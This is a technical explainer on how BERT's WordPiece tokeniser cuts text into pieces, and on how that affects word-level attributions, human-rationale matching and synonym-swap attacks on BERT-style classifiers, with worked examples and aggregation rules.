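# WordPiece tokenisation and the meaning of "word" in explanations of and attacks on BERT-style classifiers

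## How does BERT turn text into pieces?

BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018. Its tokeniser, WordPiece, cuts text into the units the model takes as input, called pieces, using a fixed vocabulary of about 30,000 of them. Common English words are in the vocabulary whole, while WordPiece builds most rarer words, names and misspellings from shorter pieces. For example, "lossless" becomes `loss` and `##less`, where the ## marks a piece that continues a word. If WordPiece can't build a word from the pieces in its vocabulary, it replaces the whole word with a single symbol, [UNK], for "unknown".

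Many people use BERT and its relatives as classifiers, which assign texts labels such as "positive" or "abusive". Researchers who study why a classifier chose a label, or how to fool it, nearly always talk about words. An attribution is a score for how much one part of the input contributed to the output, and people usually want one score per word. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, often by swapping a single word, to make the model's answer wrong while trying to keep the input's meaning the same. But the model's input consists of pieces, so any claim about a word depends on a rule for getting from pieces to words. To judge such a rule, one has to know how text is split into pieces.

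### From pieces to a label

Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, trained the model in two rounds. The first, pre-training, used 800 million words of books and 2,500 million words of English Wikipedia. They picked 15% of the pieces at random and trained the model to predict them from the text on both sides. They replaced 80% of the picked pieces with the symbol [MASK] and 10% with a random piece, and left the other 10% unchanged. The second round, fine-tuning, continues training on labelled examples of one task.

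The tokeniser splits the text into pieces and puts a special classification symbol in front. Each piece has an entry in a table of vectors, which are lists of 768 numbers in the smaller of the two original models. The model adds a second vector for the piece's position and a third that shows whether it belongs to the first or second sentence of a pair. Twelve layers then update the vector at each position using the vectors at all positions. The final vector at the classification symbol, called C, represents the whole text. Fine-tuning for K labels adds only one new matrix, W, with K rows of 768 weights. The output is softmax(CWᵀ), which converts K scores into K probabilities. With two labels, this adds 1,536 weights to the existing 110 million. The smaller model classified 93.5% of sentences correctly on SST-2, a standard set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative.

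In pre-training, BERT had to guess hidden pieces of text, which could be fragments of words. Google's release notes for the BERT code, *Smaller BERT Models* (2020), give the example of the name "Philammon", which WordPiece cuts into `phil`, `##am` and `##mon`. Random masking could hide only the middle piece, which is rather easy to guess from the other two. In 2019 Google released further versions of the large model, trained by always masking all the pieces of a word together. This raised the uncased version's score on SQuAD, a question-answering test, from 91.0 to 92.8, with no change to the vocabulary or the structure of the network.

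### From voice search to BERT

WordPiece began in speech recognition. Schuster and Nakajima (2012), in *Japanese and Korean voice search*, described how Google built voice search for two languages in which spaces are a poor guide to words, and how it handled what they called an infinite vocabulary. They needed a finite list of units that could spell anything a user might say, and they had a program learn the list from text. According to one reader's summary, *JAPANESE AND KOREAN VOICE SEARCH* (2019), the program started from about 22,000 basic characters for Japanese and 11,000 for Korean. According to another reader's notes, also titled *Japanese and Korean voice search*, the final list usually had 200,000 units.

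Google's translation team adopted the method four years later. Translation has the same difficulty with names, numbers and rare words, and *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) reports that 8,000 to 32,000 pieces gave good accuracy and fast output in every language pair the team tried. The team kept only about 500 basic characters for Western languages and replaced any other character with a symbol meaning "unknown". In the paper's example, "Jet makers feud over seat width with big orders at stake", nine of the eleven words stay whole. "Jet" becomes `_J` and `et`, and "feud" becomes `_fe` and `ud`. The underscore marks the start of a word, so a program can reassemble the original words.

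Devlin and colleagues adopted these wordpieces for BERT with a vocabulary of 30,000; *Pretraining without Wordpieces* (2022), the source of the "lossless" example, gives a more precise figure of 30,500. BERT reversed the marking, so a plain piece starts a word and a piece with ## continues one. It also handles unknown material more harshly than the translation system did, as explained below.

A footnote in *MaxMatch-Dropout* (2022) points out that "wordpiece" first meant a way of building a vocabulary by merging, whereas "WordPiece" now usually means BERT's way of cutting text with an existing vocabulary. *Tokenization as Finite-State Transduction* (2024) observes that this cutting procedure works with any subword vocabulary, however it was built.

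### Learning the vocabulary

The 2012 training procedure, as the 2019 summary copies it out, has four steps:

1. Start with an inventory of single characters.
2. Build a language model on the training text with the current inventory. A language model assigns a probability to any text, and the probability it assigns to the training text is the likelihood.
3. Of all the units one could make by joining two existing ones, add the one that raises the likelihood most.
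4. Go back to step 2, until the inventory reaches the chosen size or the likelihood hardly rises any more.

Trying every possible pair would take far too long. The second set of notes lists shortcuts, such as testing only pairs that occur in the text and making several merges in one pass. With these shortcuts, building a 200,000-unit inventory takes a few hours on one machine.

Most people now learn a simpler version. Hugging Face's *WordPiece tokenization*, a chapter in the online course of the company behind the most popular open-source library for such models, gives each adjacent pair of pieces a and b a score and merges the pair with the highest:

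score(a, b) = freq(ab) / (freq(a) × freq(b))

This formula is a reconstruction. Google never released the WordPiece training code, and Hugging Face calls its own account a "best guess" from the published literature. The division corrects for the fact that two common pieces will often occur together by chance. `un` and `##able` often occur together, but each also occurs in many other words, so they may stay separate, whereas `hu` and `##gging` rarely occur apart, so they merge early.

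The course demonstrates this on a toy corpus of five words with their counts: hug 10, pug 5, pun 12, bun 4, hugs 5. Every word starts as a string of single characters, so "hugs" is `h` `##u` `##g` `##s`. The piece `##u` occurs 36 times, `##g` 20 times and `##s` 5 times. The most common pair is `##u` with `##g`, at 20 occurrences. Byte-pair encoding (BPE), the main rival method, would merge that pair first because it takes the most frequent pair. The pair's WordPiece score is 20 / (36 × 20) = 1/36. The pair `##g` and `##s` occurs only 5 times, but its score is 5 / (20 × 5) = 1/20, the highest in the corpus, so the first new piece is `##gs`.

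We can compare this score with the likelihood rule of 2012 on the same corpus by using the simplest possible language model, in which each piece's probability is its share of all the pieces, regardless of its neighbours. Joining one a to one b replaces p(a) × p(b) with p(ab), so the gain in log-likelihood for that occurrence is about log[p(ab) / (p(a) × p(b))]. This equals the logarithm of the score plus a constant, so the score ranks pairs by their gain per occurrence. The likelihood of the whole corpus depends on the total gain, which also grows with the number of occurrences. The last column of the table gives the total gain, in natural logarithms, after recomputing every frequency.

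| Pair | Occurrences | Score | Rise in log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| `##u` + `##g` | 20 | 1/36 | 28.0 |
| `p` + `##u` | 17 | 1/36 | 23.0 |
| `##u` + `##n` | 16 | 1/36 | 21.4 |
| `h` + `##u` | 15 | 1/36 | 19.8 |
| `##g` + `##s` | 5 | 1/20 | 9.2 |
| `b` + `##u` | 4 | 1/36 | 4.7 |

With this language model, the 2012 rule would pick `##u` and `##g`, the same first merge as BPE. The pair with the highest score, `##g` and `##s`, comes fifth out of six. The translation team also described its aim as finding the vocabulary that cuts the training text into the fewest pieces. `##u` and `##g` win by that measure too, since merging them shortens the corpus from 113 pieces to 93, while merging `##g` and `##s` shortens it only to 108. These results don't establish what Google's code does, because a different language model could give different gains. But they do mean that the standard formula probably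 approximates "raise the likelihood most" less closely than the usual presentation suggests.

The course next adds `hu` and then `hug`, but this third merge looks like a mistake. After the first two merges, `hu` and `##g` occur 15 times each and appear side by side 10 times, so their score is 10 / (15 × 15) = 2/45, not the 1/15 the course gives. Only `hu` with `##gs` scores 1/15, so by the formula the third new piece should be `hugs`. This doesn't affect the cutting examples below, because cutting works with any list. They use the course's list: `b`, `h`, `p`, `##g`, `##n`, `##s`, `##u`, `##gs`, `hu`, `hug`.

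Public tools for training a new "WordPiece" vocabulary do not follow Google's procedure, and often do not use the formula either. Hugging Face's library uses BPE for this step because its developers are not sure how WordPiece works internally. *Subword tokenizers*, a tutorial for Google's TensorFlow library, uses a top-down method that starts with whole words. Most BERT users never have this problem because they download the vocabulary with the model.

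### Cutting a text

A text goes through normalisation, then splitting, then cutting. Normalisation cleans up the characters. For uncased BERT models, the tokeniser also lowercases the text and strips accents, so "John Smith" becomes "john smith" and "café" becomes "cafe". An uncased model therefore cannot tell "US" from "us". Cased models keep capitals and accents.

Next, the tokeniser splits the text into pre-tokens at spaces and punctuation. Each punctuation mark is its own pre-token. Each Chinese character is too, because the tokeniser puts spaces around it before splitting. No piece can span two pre-tokens.

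WordPiece then cuts each pre-token separately, using a method called maximum matching, or MaxMatch, which programmers have used to segment Chinese since the 1980s. It looks for the longest piece in the vocabulary that matches the beginning of the pre-token and cuts that piece off. It puts ## in front of the rest and repeats the search until nothing is left. *Fast WordPiece Tokenization* (Song, Salcianu and colleagues, 2020) uses the example "john johanson's". This is first split into the pre-tokens "john", "johanson", the apostrophe and "s", which WordPiece may then cut into `john`, `johan`, `##son`, `'` and `s`.

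"Bugs" does not occur in the toy corpus, but the toy vocabulary can handle it:

1. The candidates at the start are `bugs`, `bug`, `bu` and `b`. Only `b` is in the vocabulary, so WordPiece cuts off `b`, and `##ugs` remains.
2. Neither `##ugs` nor `##ug` is in the vocabulary, but `##u` is. `##gs` remains.
3. `##gs` is in the vocabulary as it stands. The result is `b`, `##u`, `##gs`.

"Bum" starts the same way. WordPiece cuts off `b` and then `##u`, which leaves `##m`. The vocabulary has no `##m`, and a single letter can't be shortened further, so WordPiece discards the two pieces it found and outputs [UNK] for the entire word. "Mug" also becomes [UNK] because the vocabulary has no `m` for its first letter, even though it has `##u` and `##g`.

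A whole pre-token becomes a single [UNK] if at any point no piece in the vocabulary matches the beginning of what remains, or if the pre-token is longer than a set limit. BERT therefore loses the whole word around an unknown character, whereas the translation system of 2016 lost only the character. The length limit depends on the software. In TensorFlow's *text.WordpieceTokenizer* it is 100 bytes by default, while in epfLLM's *megatron.tokenizer.bert_tokenization.WordpieceTokenizer*, a port of BERT's original code, it is 200 characters. Few ordinary words come near either limit, though a long web address without punctuation or a line of text with its spaces missing could. TensorFlow also has an option to split out unknown characters one by one, but it is off by default.

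WordPiece never revises a cut. Suppose a vocabulary held just `a`, `ab` and `##bc`. The string "abc" could be split into `a` and `##bc`, but WordPiece takes the longest match at the start, `ab`, which leaves `##c`. Since `##c` is not in the vocabulary, the whole string becomes [UNK]. This matters little for English in practice, because BERT's English vocabularies contain the letters a to z both plain and with ##. The search therefore always finds at least a one-letter match, and a string of these letters can become [UNK] only if it is too long. An odd or misspelt English word normally becomes several pieces, and [UNK] arises mainly from characters the vocabulary lacks, such as many emoji.

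A small vocabulary can lack some capital letters. Hugging Face trains a 70-piece cased vocabulary on four sentences. With it, "Hugging" becomes `Hugg`, `##i`, `##n`, `##g`, but "HOgging" becomes [UNK] because the vocabulary has no `##O`. The exclamation mark in "This is the Hugging Face course!" also becomes [UNK], because the training sentences contained none.

With a given vocabulary, WordPiece always cuts the same text into the same pieces. Song and colleagues built a faster version, whose running time grows linearly with the length of the input, and compared it with the Hugging Face and TensorFlow tokenisers on several million words. All three produced identical pieces. On general text, the new version ran 8.2 times as fast as Hugging Face's and 5.1 times as fast as TensorFlow's.

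BERT receives text as a list of numbers. R Project's *basic usage*, the manual of a WordPiece package that includes BERT's released vocabularies, shows that the uncased vocabulary splits "I like tacos!" into `i`, `like`, `ta`, `##cos` and `!`, which become 1045, 2066, 11937, 13186 and 999. Each number identifies one vector in the model's table. The number 13186 doesn't encode the letters c, o and s, or how the piece sounds. Anything BERT has learned about the spelling of `##cos` must have come indirectly, from the contexts in which the piece occurred during pre-training.

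### Other subword tokenisers

Like WordPiece, BPE builds its vocabulary by merging characters into longer pieces. But BPE stores the list of merges and replays them in order on each new word, while WordPiece stores only the final vocabulary, so the two can cut a word differently even after the same training. With the ordered toy merges `##gs`, `hu` and `hug`, BPE joins the g and the s of "hugs" first and ends with `hu` and `##gs`. WordPiece finds `hug` at the start and ends with `hug` and `##s`. In BPE, an unknown character also does not affect the rest of the word. Byte-level BPE, which GPT-2 and BERT's successor RoBERTa use, starts from the 256 possible values of a byte, so it can represent any text without an unknown symbol. Unigram starts with a vocabulary that is much too large and repeatedly removes the pieces whose removal least reduces the likelihood of the corpus. It cuts a word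 into its most probable segmentation, so it is not bound by a bad first cut, as WordPiece can be. *MaxMatch-Dropout* reports that models with WordPiece did worse in its experiments than models with BPE or Unigram, and gives speed as WordPiece's advantage.

### Fertility

The usual measure of how finely a tokeniser cuts is its fertility, the average number of pieces it produces per word. A fertility of 1 would mean that every word stays whole. (It could also mean that every word became [UNK], which counts as one piece, so a low figure is not always good news.) The examples above give these values:

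| Text | Whitespace words | Pre-tokens | Pieces | Pieces per whitespace word | Pieces per pre-token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the service focuses on lossless audio | 6 | 6 | 7 | 1.17 | 1.17 |
| I like tacos! | 3 | 4 | 5 | 1.67 | 1.25 |
| john johanson's | 2 | 4 | 5 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| This is the Hugging Face course! (70-piece vocabulary) | 6 | 7 | 19 | 3.17 | 2.71 |

A whitespace word here is a stretch of text between two spaces. With the tiny vocabulary in the last row, "course" alone takes six pieces, one per letter. In the row above it, fertility doubles from 1.25 to 2.50 when "johanson's" is counted as one word instead of three, even though the pieces stay the same.

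## What counts as a word?

Papers about BERT classifiers use "word" and "token" for at least five different units. A common English word such as "camera" is a single unit under all of them. They differ over punctuation, contractions, compounds and suffixes, which can matter a great deal to a classifier, since an English negation is often half of a contraction. The sentence "The state-of-the-art camera isn't disappointing." shows the differences:

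| Unit | What sets the boundaries | The example sentence | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whitespace word | spaces | The / state-of-the-art / camera / isn't / disappointing. | 5 |
| Annotated token | the software that prepared the dataset, here spaCy | The / state / - / of / - / the / - / art / camera / is / n't / disappointing / . | 13 |
| Pre-token | BERT's splitting at spaces and punctuation | the / state / - / of / - / the / - / art / camera / isn / ' / t / disappointing / . | 14 |
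| Piece | the WordPiece vocabulary | the pre-tokens, some perhaps cut further | 14 or more |
| Synonym-list entry | the attacker's dictionary | for example camera, disappointing | depends on the list |

The 14 pre-tokens are nine runs of letters and five punctuation marks. No piece can span two pre-tokens, so the sentence has at least 14 pieces. It has exactly 14 if the vocabulary contains every pre-token whole.

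The annotated token comes from research on human explanations. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) brought together seven datasets in which people had marked the evidence for each label. Annotators marked single words in e-SNLI, a set of sentence pairs, but longer stretches in film reviews and whole sentences in most of the other datasets. The average marked stretch is under 2 tokens long in e-SNLI and about 110 in BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages. *ERASER* split all the texts with spaCy, a general-purpose language-processing library, so its tokens are spaCy tokens, regardless of what unit the annotator had in mind.

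spaCy divides "isn't" into "is" and "n't", as linguists usually do, while BERT's pre-tokeniser divides it into "isn", an apostrophe and "t". These boundaries cross. The pre-token "isn" contains all of "is" and the first letter of "n't", so we can't get one set of units by merging units of the other.

An attacker who swaps words for synonyms can change only the words in the synonym list. A list that includes "disappointing" won't include "disappointing." with a full stop, so the attack software must first separate the punctuation from the word. It also needs a rule for handling "isn't" and "state-of-the-art". That rule affects how much of the text an attack appears to change, as discussed below.

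### Getting from pieces back to words

The ## marks suggest a simple rule: attach every piece that begins with ## to the piece before it. The BERT tokeniser in libai, an open-source library, does this in one line of code, which puts a space between all the pieces and then deletes each space that comes before ##. For the example sentence, an uncased model's pieces become:

the state - of - the - art camera isn ' t disappointing .

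The result has 14 units, because gluing the pieces back together undoes only the splits that WordPiece made. The pre-tokeniser had already split the text at punctuation without marking where. The pieces for "isn't" and "isn ' t" are the same, so the pieces alone are not enough to recover which one the writer typed.

Rejoining the ## pieces gives a different result if nothing splits the text at punctuation first. TensorFlow's WordPiece function leaves that step to other code. In its documentation, the function receives "they're" whole and cuts it into `they`, `##'` and `##re`, which rejoin as "they're". Two programs that both use WordPiece and ## marks can therefore restore different "words" from the same text.

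Character offsets solve the problem. An offset records where in the original text a piece starts and ends. Counting characters from 0, and giving the end as the first position after the piece, the last part of the example looks like this:

| Piece | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| `isn` | 28 | 31 |
| `'` | 31 | 32 |
| `t` | 32 | 33 |
| `disappointing` | 34 | 47 |
| `.` | 47 | 48 |

The first three pieces touch, so they belong to the same whitespace word. The gap between 33 and 34 is the space. To recover the whitespace words, a program splits the original text at spaces, notes where each word starts and ends, and assigns each piece to the word that contains it. "State-of-the-art" runs from 4 to 20 and gets seven pieces. The same method works for spaCy tokens or for a span that an annotator highlighted, because they all refer to positions in the same text.

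Hugging Face's *Fast tokenizers’ special powers*, another chapter of its course, recommends offsets because rules based on ## work only for BERT-like tokenisers. Offsets also stay correct when the tokeniser changes the text. A search for the piece `cafe` in the original would miss "café", but the piece's offsets still mark the right four characters. In another example from Hugging Face, an emoji has become [UNK], and the offsets 26 to 27 still locate it in the original, whereas gluing the pieces together could only return the string "[UNK]".

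Software that numbers the words in a sentence may count punctuation marks as words. The course chapter runs BERT's cased tokeniser on "My name is Sylvain and I work at Hugging Face in Brooklyn." and calls `word_ids`, which gives all four pieces of "Sylvain" the number 3. But it gives "Brooklyn" 11 and the full stop 12, so it counts 13 pre-tokens in a sentence of 12 whitespace words. According to a reply in the forum thread *What is a "word"?*, words in this library are whatever pre-tokenisation produces. The chapter wrongly describes "I'll" as two words for a tokeniser that splits at punctuation. BERT's tokeniser splits it into three, "I", the apostrophe and "ll".

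Offsets from different programs may also use different units. TensorFlow counts bytes rather than characters. In UTF-8, the usual encoding, "é" takes two bytes, so after one "café" every byte offset is one higher than the character offset, and mixing the two would shift every later mark by one position.

### Copying human marks to pieces

People mark words, but training a model on their marks, or scoring the marks against BERT's pieces, requires a label for every piece. Label projection copies the mark on a word to all of its pieces. Mihaila (2026), in *Learning to Explain*, used it to train a small network that predicts human marks from BERT's attention weights, the numbers that control how much each position draws on every other. If people had marked any part of a word, all its pieces counted as marked. When the marks are stretches of characters, the method in *Aligning Attention with Human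 Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) uses the tokeniser's offsets to find the pieces they cover.

Projection changes how much of the text is marked. Assume that the vocabulary contains all 14 pre-tokens of the example. A mark on "state-of-the-art" covers one whitespace word in five, or 20%, but seven pieces in 14, or 50%. A mark on "camera" also covers 20% of the whitespace words, but only 7% of the pieces. In general:

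share of pieces marked = share of words marked × (pieces per marked word / pieces per word)

For "state-of-the-art" this is 0.2 × (7 / 2.8) = 0.5. The share stays the same only if marked words have as many pieces as other words on average. They probably often have more, since people tend to mark content words and skip very common ones such as "the". In training, each piece of a marked word is also a separate positive example, so a word with four pieces produces four times as many examples as a word with one.

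The unit also affects plausibility, which is how well an explanation agrees with what people marked. Suppose a person marks "isn't disappointing" and an explanation picks out only "disappointing". Everything it picked is right, so its precision is 1. Its recall, the share of the marked units that it found, depends on how many units "isn't" is. F1 combines precision and recall into one score (the full stop is left out here):

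| Unit | Marked by the person | Found | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whitespace word | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| spaCy token | 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Pre-token | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

The explanation and the human mark are the same in all three rows. The differences would probably be smaller over a whole test set, since most words are a single unit by any definition. But the differences between explanation methods are also small. On film-review sentences, Mihaila's network reached an F1 of 0.398, compared with 0.350 for the best of the 13 other methods.

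A related problem arises when researchers choose how many units an explanation may pick. Mihaila let each of the other methods pick its K highest-scoring tokens, where K is the average number of words that annotators marked (3 for the film reviews). If these tokens are pieces, `isn`, `'` and `t` could fill all three places. But the paper's appendix also describes merging piece scores into word scores before evaluation, so the methods may have picked three whole words instead. The description fits both readings, which would give the other methods different scores.

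Projection needs a further rule when a piece overlaps two annotated tokens. If someone marks only "n't" in "isn't", the piece `isn` is partly inside the mark. A rule that accepts any overlap would label `isn`, but a rule that requires the whole piece to be inside the mark would not. This happens in practice, since one of Mihaila's film-review examples has "n't" as a unit.

Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, compared four models whose tokenisers split the same text differently. They trained each model to find the marked tokens, then divided its F1 by that of a baseline that gives every token the most common label. This adjusts for differences in the share of marked tokens, but words split into many pieces still carry extra weight.

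### Chinese

Written Chinese has no spaces between words, so the sentence 我不喜欢这部电影。 ("I don't like this film.") is a single whitespace word. BERT's pre-tokeniser splits it into nine pre-tokens, one for each of the eight characters and one for the full stop. Neither division matches the words in a dictionary, where 喜欢 ("like") and 电影 ("film") have two characters each. An attribution for 电, which alone means "electricity", is a score for half of the word for "film". The piece has no ## to show this, because the pre-tokeniser separated the characters before WordPiece ran.

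Offsets can't help with Chinese text, because it has no marked word boundaries to align with, so something has to segment it into words first. libai has an option, off by default, to do this with a program called jieba. WordPiece then receives each Chinese word whole and can mark its later characters with ##, so that gluing the pieces together restores jieba's words. The option exists for whole-word masking in pre-training. Using it for explanations would make the "word" depend on jieba, and another segmenter might place some boundaries differently.

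Japanese mixes Chinese characters with the phonetic script kana. Under the rule for Chinese characters, the tokeniser isolates each Chinese character in Japanese text but leaves runs of kana together. The reason given in a code comment is that kana is used to write space-separated words, but ordinary Japanese doesn't put spaces between words. Elsewhere, the same code includes advice to turn the rule off for Japanese.

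The unit can also change between languages in a comparison, which is easy to miss. In *Lost in Interpretation* (2026), the procedure for matching explanations to human ones splits English into words but Chinese, Hindi, Arabic and Bengali into characters, even though Hindi, Arabic and Bengali put spaces between words. The procedure also ignores matches shorter than two tokens, to filter out accidental overlaps. That minimum is two words in English but only two letters in Arabic, and two letters match by accident far more often. A difference in plausibility between English and Arabic could therefore come partly from the matching rule.

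### Turkish

Turkish puts spaces between words, but a single word can express what takes a phrase in English. "Evlerimizden" means "from our houses" and consists of four morphemes, the smallest meaningful parts of a word: *ev* (house), *ler* (plural), *imiz* (our) and *den* (from). "Beğenmedim" ("I did not like it") contains both the stem for "like" and the negative suffix *me*. An explanation that scores whole words can score "not" separately in English, but it gives the Turkish verb and its negation a single score.

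Pieces would be a better unit if they matched morphemes. Altinok (2026), in *Optimal Turkish Subword Strategies at Scale*, tested this by training WordPiece tokenisers with 2,000 to 128,000 pieces on about 5, 20 and 80 gigabytes of Turkish text. "Evlerimizden" came out differently depending on the size of the vocabulary:

- With 2,000 to 10,000 pieces, on the two larger collections of text, it fell apart into 12 single letters.
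- With 20,000 to 32,000, it became `ev`, `##lerimiz`, `##den`, or just `ev`, `##lerimizden`.
- With 52,000 to 128,000, it became `evlerimiz` and `##den` (the paper prints `##de`, apparently a misprint).

None of these matches the four-morpheme division. On the smallest collection, fertility fell from 6.3 pieces per word with a vocabulary of 2,000 pieces to 1.5 with 32,000 and 1.14 with 128,000. A large vocabulary can also put a boundary in the wrong place. "Evleriniz" ("your houses") consists of *ev*, *ler* and *iniz*, but the tokeniser split it into `evlerini` and `##z`, which cuts through the last suffix.

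Altinok then compared the cuts with a set of words already divided into morphemes. A vocabulary of 32,000 pieces gave the best average result, with 76% of the cuts falling on a morpheme boundary and 62% of the morpheme boundaries having a cut. Across vocabulary sizes, the cuts matched morpheme boundaries better in common nouns than in common verbs. Only 18% of the verbs had a cut at the end of the stem, so the score for a piece of a verb usually mixes the stem with a suffix or covers only part of the stem.

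These averages leave out the vocabulary sizes 2,000, 20,000 and 128,000 because some of those tokenisers split each test word into about 18 pieces. But for the middle collection, one of the collections said to have this problem, the paper's fertility table lists 2.1 pieces per word at 20,000 and 1.15 at 128,000. The paper does not explain this conflict, so I would trust its individual examples more than its exact percentages.

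Altinok also uses two definitions of a word in one illustration of fertility. The example sentence, which means "We left our houses and returned to Ankara.", is split into 13 pieces, with "Ankara'ya" ("to Ankara") as `Ankara`, `##'`, `##ya`. Counting "Ankara'ya" as one word and the full stop as another gives six words and a fertility of 2.17. But for the share of pieces that continue a word, Altinok counts five, leaving out `##'` and `##ya`. That is right only if the apostrophe splits the word, as it does in BERT, and the sentence would then have eight units and a fertility of 1.63.

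### Stating the unit

To repeat a word-level result, a reader needs to know where each word begins and ends. In *Explaining News Bias Detection*, Ghosh (2025) computed word scores for two classifiers by grouping pieces according to "tokenizer boundary markers" and the original text. At least one of the classifiers is a RoBERTa model, whose pieces record a preceding space, so its markers would keep "isn't" together, while BERT's would split it. Ghosh then applied normalisation steps to correct tokenisation artefacts, but the description doesn't specify them, so a reader can't tell how many words "isn't" counts as.

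Altinok's description of the morpheme comparison is much closer to what a reader needs. It names the unit (text between spaces), the alignment method (character offsets) and the treatment of capitals, hyphens and punctuation. For explanations and attacks, a paper should state:

- which text the definition applies to, since some datasets store text that is already split, with "is n't" as two units
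- the splitting rule, or the software and its version, including what happens to apostrophes, hyphens and punctuation at the end of a word
- how pieces are matched to words, and what happens when a piece overlaps two of them
- which unit each count uses, including K, minimum match lengths and the total in any percentage
- the rule for combining piece scores, if there is one.

For English, the definition can be short: "A word is a stretch of the original text between spaces, without any punctuation at its ends. Each piece belongs to the word that contains its first character, and pieces of the removed punctuation belong to no word." If the vocabulary contains every pre-token, the example sentence has five words under this definition, with 1, 7, 1, 3 and 1 pieces, and the full stop belongs to none of them. A definition for Chinese would also have to name the segmenter.

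## How do piece scores become a word score?

Even when every piece belongs to a known word, a word with three pieces still has three scores. An aggregation rule turns them into one, for example by adding or averaging them. Which rule makes sense depends on what the piece scores mean. Three common methods score all the pieces at once using numbers from inside the model: attention weights, gradient times input and integrated gradients. (Other methods, including most that estimate Shapley values, remove parts of the text and measure how the output changes.)

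### Scoring the pieces

In each layer of the smaller BERT model, 12 units called heads compute attention weights, which control how much each position draws on the others. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, describe the calculation. From the vector at each position, a head computes three shorter vectors: a query q, a key k and a value v. The attention weight from position i to position j is

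αᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ) / Σₗ exp(qᵢ · kₗ)

The head's output at position i is the sum of all the values vⱼ, each multiplied by its weight αᵢⱼ. The weights from any one position are positive and add up to 1. (BERT divides each product q · k by 8 before computing the weights, which this formula leaves out.) In a classifier, the obvious score for a piece is the weight from the classification symbol to that piece, because the label depends on the symbol's final vector.

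An attention weight measures how much of a piece's value vector a head mixes in, not how much the label depends on the piece. Clark and colleagues found that in layers 6 to 10, over half of BERT's attention goes to the separator, a symbol that marks the end of a text, yet changing this attention hardly changes BERT's output. They suspect that a head attends to the separator when the head's function does not apply. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Pinter and colleagues, 2020) also points out that the vector at a position may contain information from the whole text, so a high weight on `##less` in a late layer may be due to other pieces.

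Gradient times input starts from the model's score for a class, f. The gradient tells us how fast f would change if we slightly changed one of the 768 numbers in a piece's vector. Multiplying each number by its gradient and adding up the results gives the score of piece i:

GIᵢ = Σₖ xᵢₖ · ∂f/∂xᵢₖ

If f were a linear function of the vector, the score would equal the fall in f when the vector is replaced with zeros. BERT is not linear, so the score only approximates that fall. A piece with a positive score counts towards the class, and one with a negative score counts against it. A simpler method averages the absolute values of the gradients, but Mohebbi, Modarressi and Pilehvar (2021), in *Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results*, note that this measures only sensitivity and loses the direction.

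Integrated gradients uses gradients from many inputs that lie between a baseline and the real text. The baseline x̄ can be a text in which every piece is [UNK]. The score is

IGᵢ = Σₖ (xᵢₖ − x̄ᵢₖ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x̄ + t(x − x̄))/∂xᵢₖ dt

At t = 0 the input is the baseline, and at t = 1 it is the real text. Software approximates the integral with a sum over steps. *More Than Words* (Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) used 300 steps, and *LRG at SemEval-2021 Task 4* (Sharma, Pandey and colleagues, 2021) used 25.

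The scores from integrated gradients add up to f(x) − f(x̄), the output for the real text minus the output for the baseline. By the chain rule, the rate at which f changes at each point on the path is the sum, over every number in every piece, of (x − x̄) times the gradient. Integrating that rate along the path gives the total change. I call a method with this property additive.

Gradient times input is not additive in general. Take the model f = a × b, where a = 2 and b = 3, so f = 6. The gradient is 3 for a and 2 for b, so each input gets a score of 6, and the total of 12 is twice the output. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero instead averages the gradient for a as it rises from 0 to 3 along the path, which gives 1.5, and multiplies that by 2. Each input gets a score of 3, and the total is 6, which matches the output. BERT multiplies queries by keys in every layer, so its outputs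 depend on many such products.

*DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) scores tokens without using gradients. It splits every vector inside a language model into one part per input token and passes the parts through the layers, keeping the attention weights fixed. The token scores add up exactly to the model's output score.

### Five aggregation rules

Suppose WordPiece cuts "ailments" into `ai`, `##lm` and `##ents`, with scores of 0.10, 0.05 and 0.15. The same text contains "bad" (0.20) and "awful" (0.12), which are one piece each. In another text, `loss` scores −0.3 and `##less` scores +0.3 for the label "positive". I invented all of these scores to show how the rules differ:

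| Rule | Word score | "ailments" | Rank beside "bad" and "awful" | "lossless" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | total of the piece scores | 0.30 | 1st | 0 |
| Mean | total divided by the number of pieces | 0.10 | 3rd | 0 |
| Maximum | highest piece score | 0.15 | 2nd | +0.3 |
| First piece | score of the first piece only | 0.10 | 3rd | −0.3 |
| Sum of absolute values | total after dropping minus signs | 0.30 | 1st | 0.6 |

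An explanation that shows only the most important word would show "ailments" under two of the rules and "bad" under the other three, although the model and the piece scores are the same. The rule also determines whether "lossless" counts for the label (maximum), against it (first piece), or not at all (sum or mean).

The zero for "lossless" may be correct. If the method is additive, it means the two pieces together made no net difference compared with the baseline. But a reader could easily misread it as meaning that the model didn't use the word. The sum of absolute values shows that the pieces had an effect, but not in which direction.

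Taking the maximum is risky when scores are signed. A word with pieces at −0.40 and +0.05 gets +0.05, so strong evidence against a label turns into weak evidence for it. One could instead take the score furthest from zero and keep its sign, but "maximum" in a paper could refer to either rule.

### What each rule preserves

With an additive method, summing the piece scores within each word preserves their total. For example, if every piece outside "ailments", "bad" and "awful" scores zero, and the output is 0.20 for the baseline and 0.82 for the real text, the piece scores add up to the difference, 0.62. The summed word scores do too (0.30 + 0.20 + 0.12). Word scores add up to only 0.42 if they are calculated with the mean and 0.47 with the maximum, so part of the difference is not assigned to any word.

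Zafar and colleagues use this property to build sentence scores from piece scores. They conclude that, among gradient-based methods, only those whose scores add up to the class score allow this. The case for summing is particularly good with integrated gradients, because the formula already adds up the contributions of single numbers. The summed score of "ailments" is therefore exactly what we would get by treating its three vectors as one vector of 2,304 numbers. With Shapley values, which are also additive, the value of a whole word can differ from the sum of its pieces' values.

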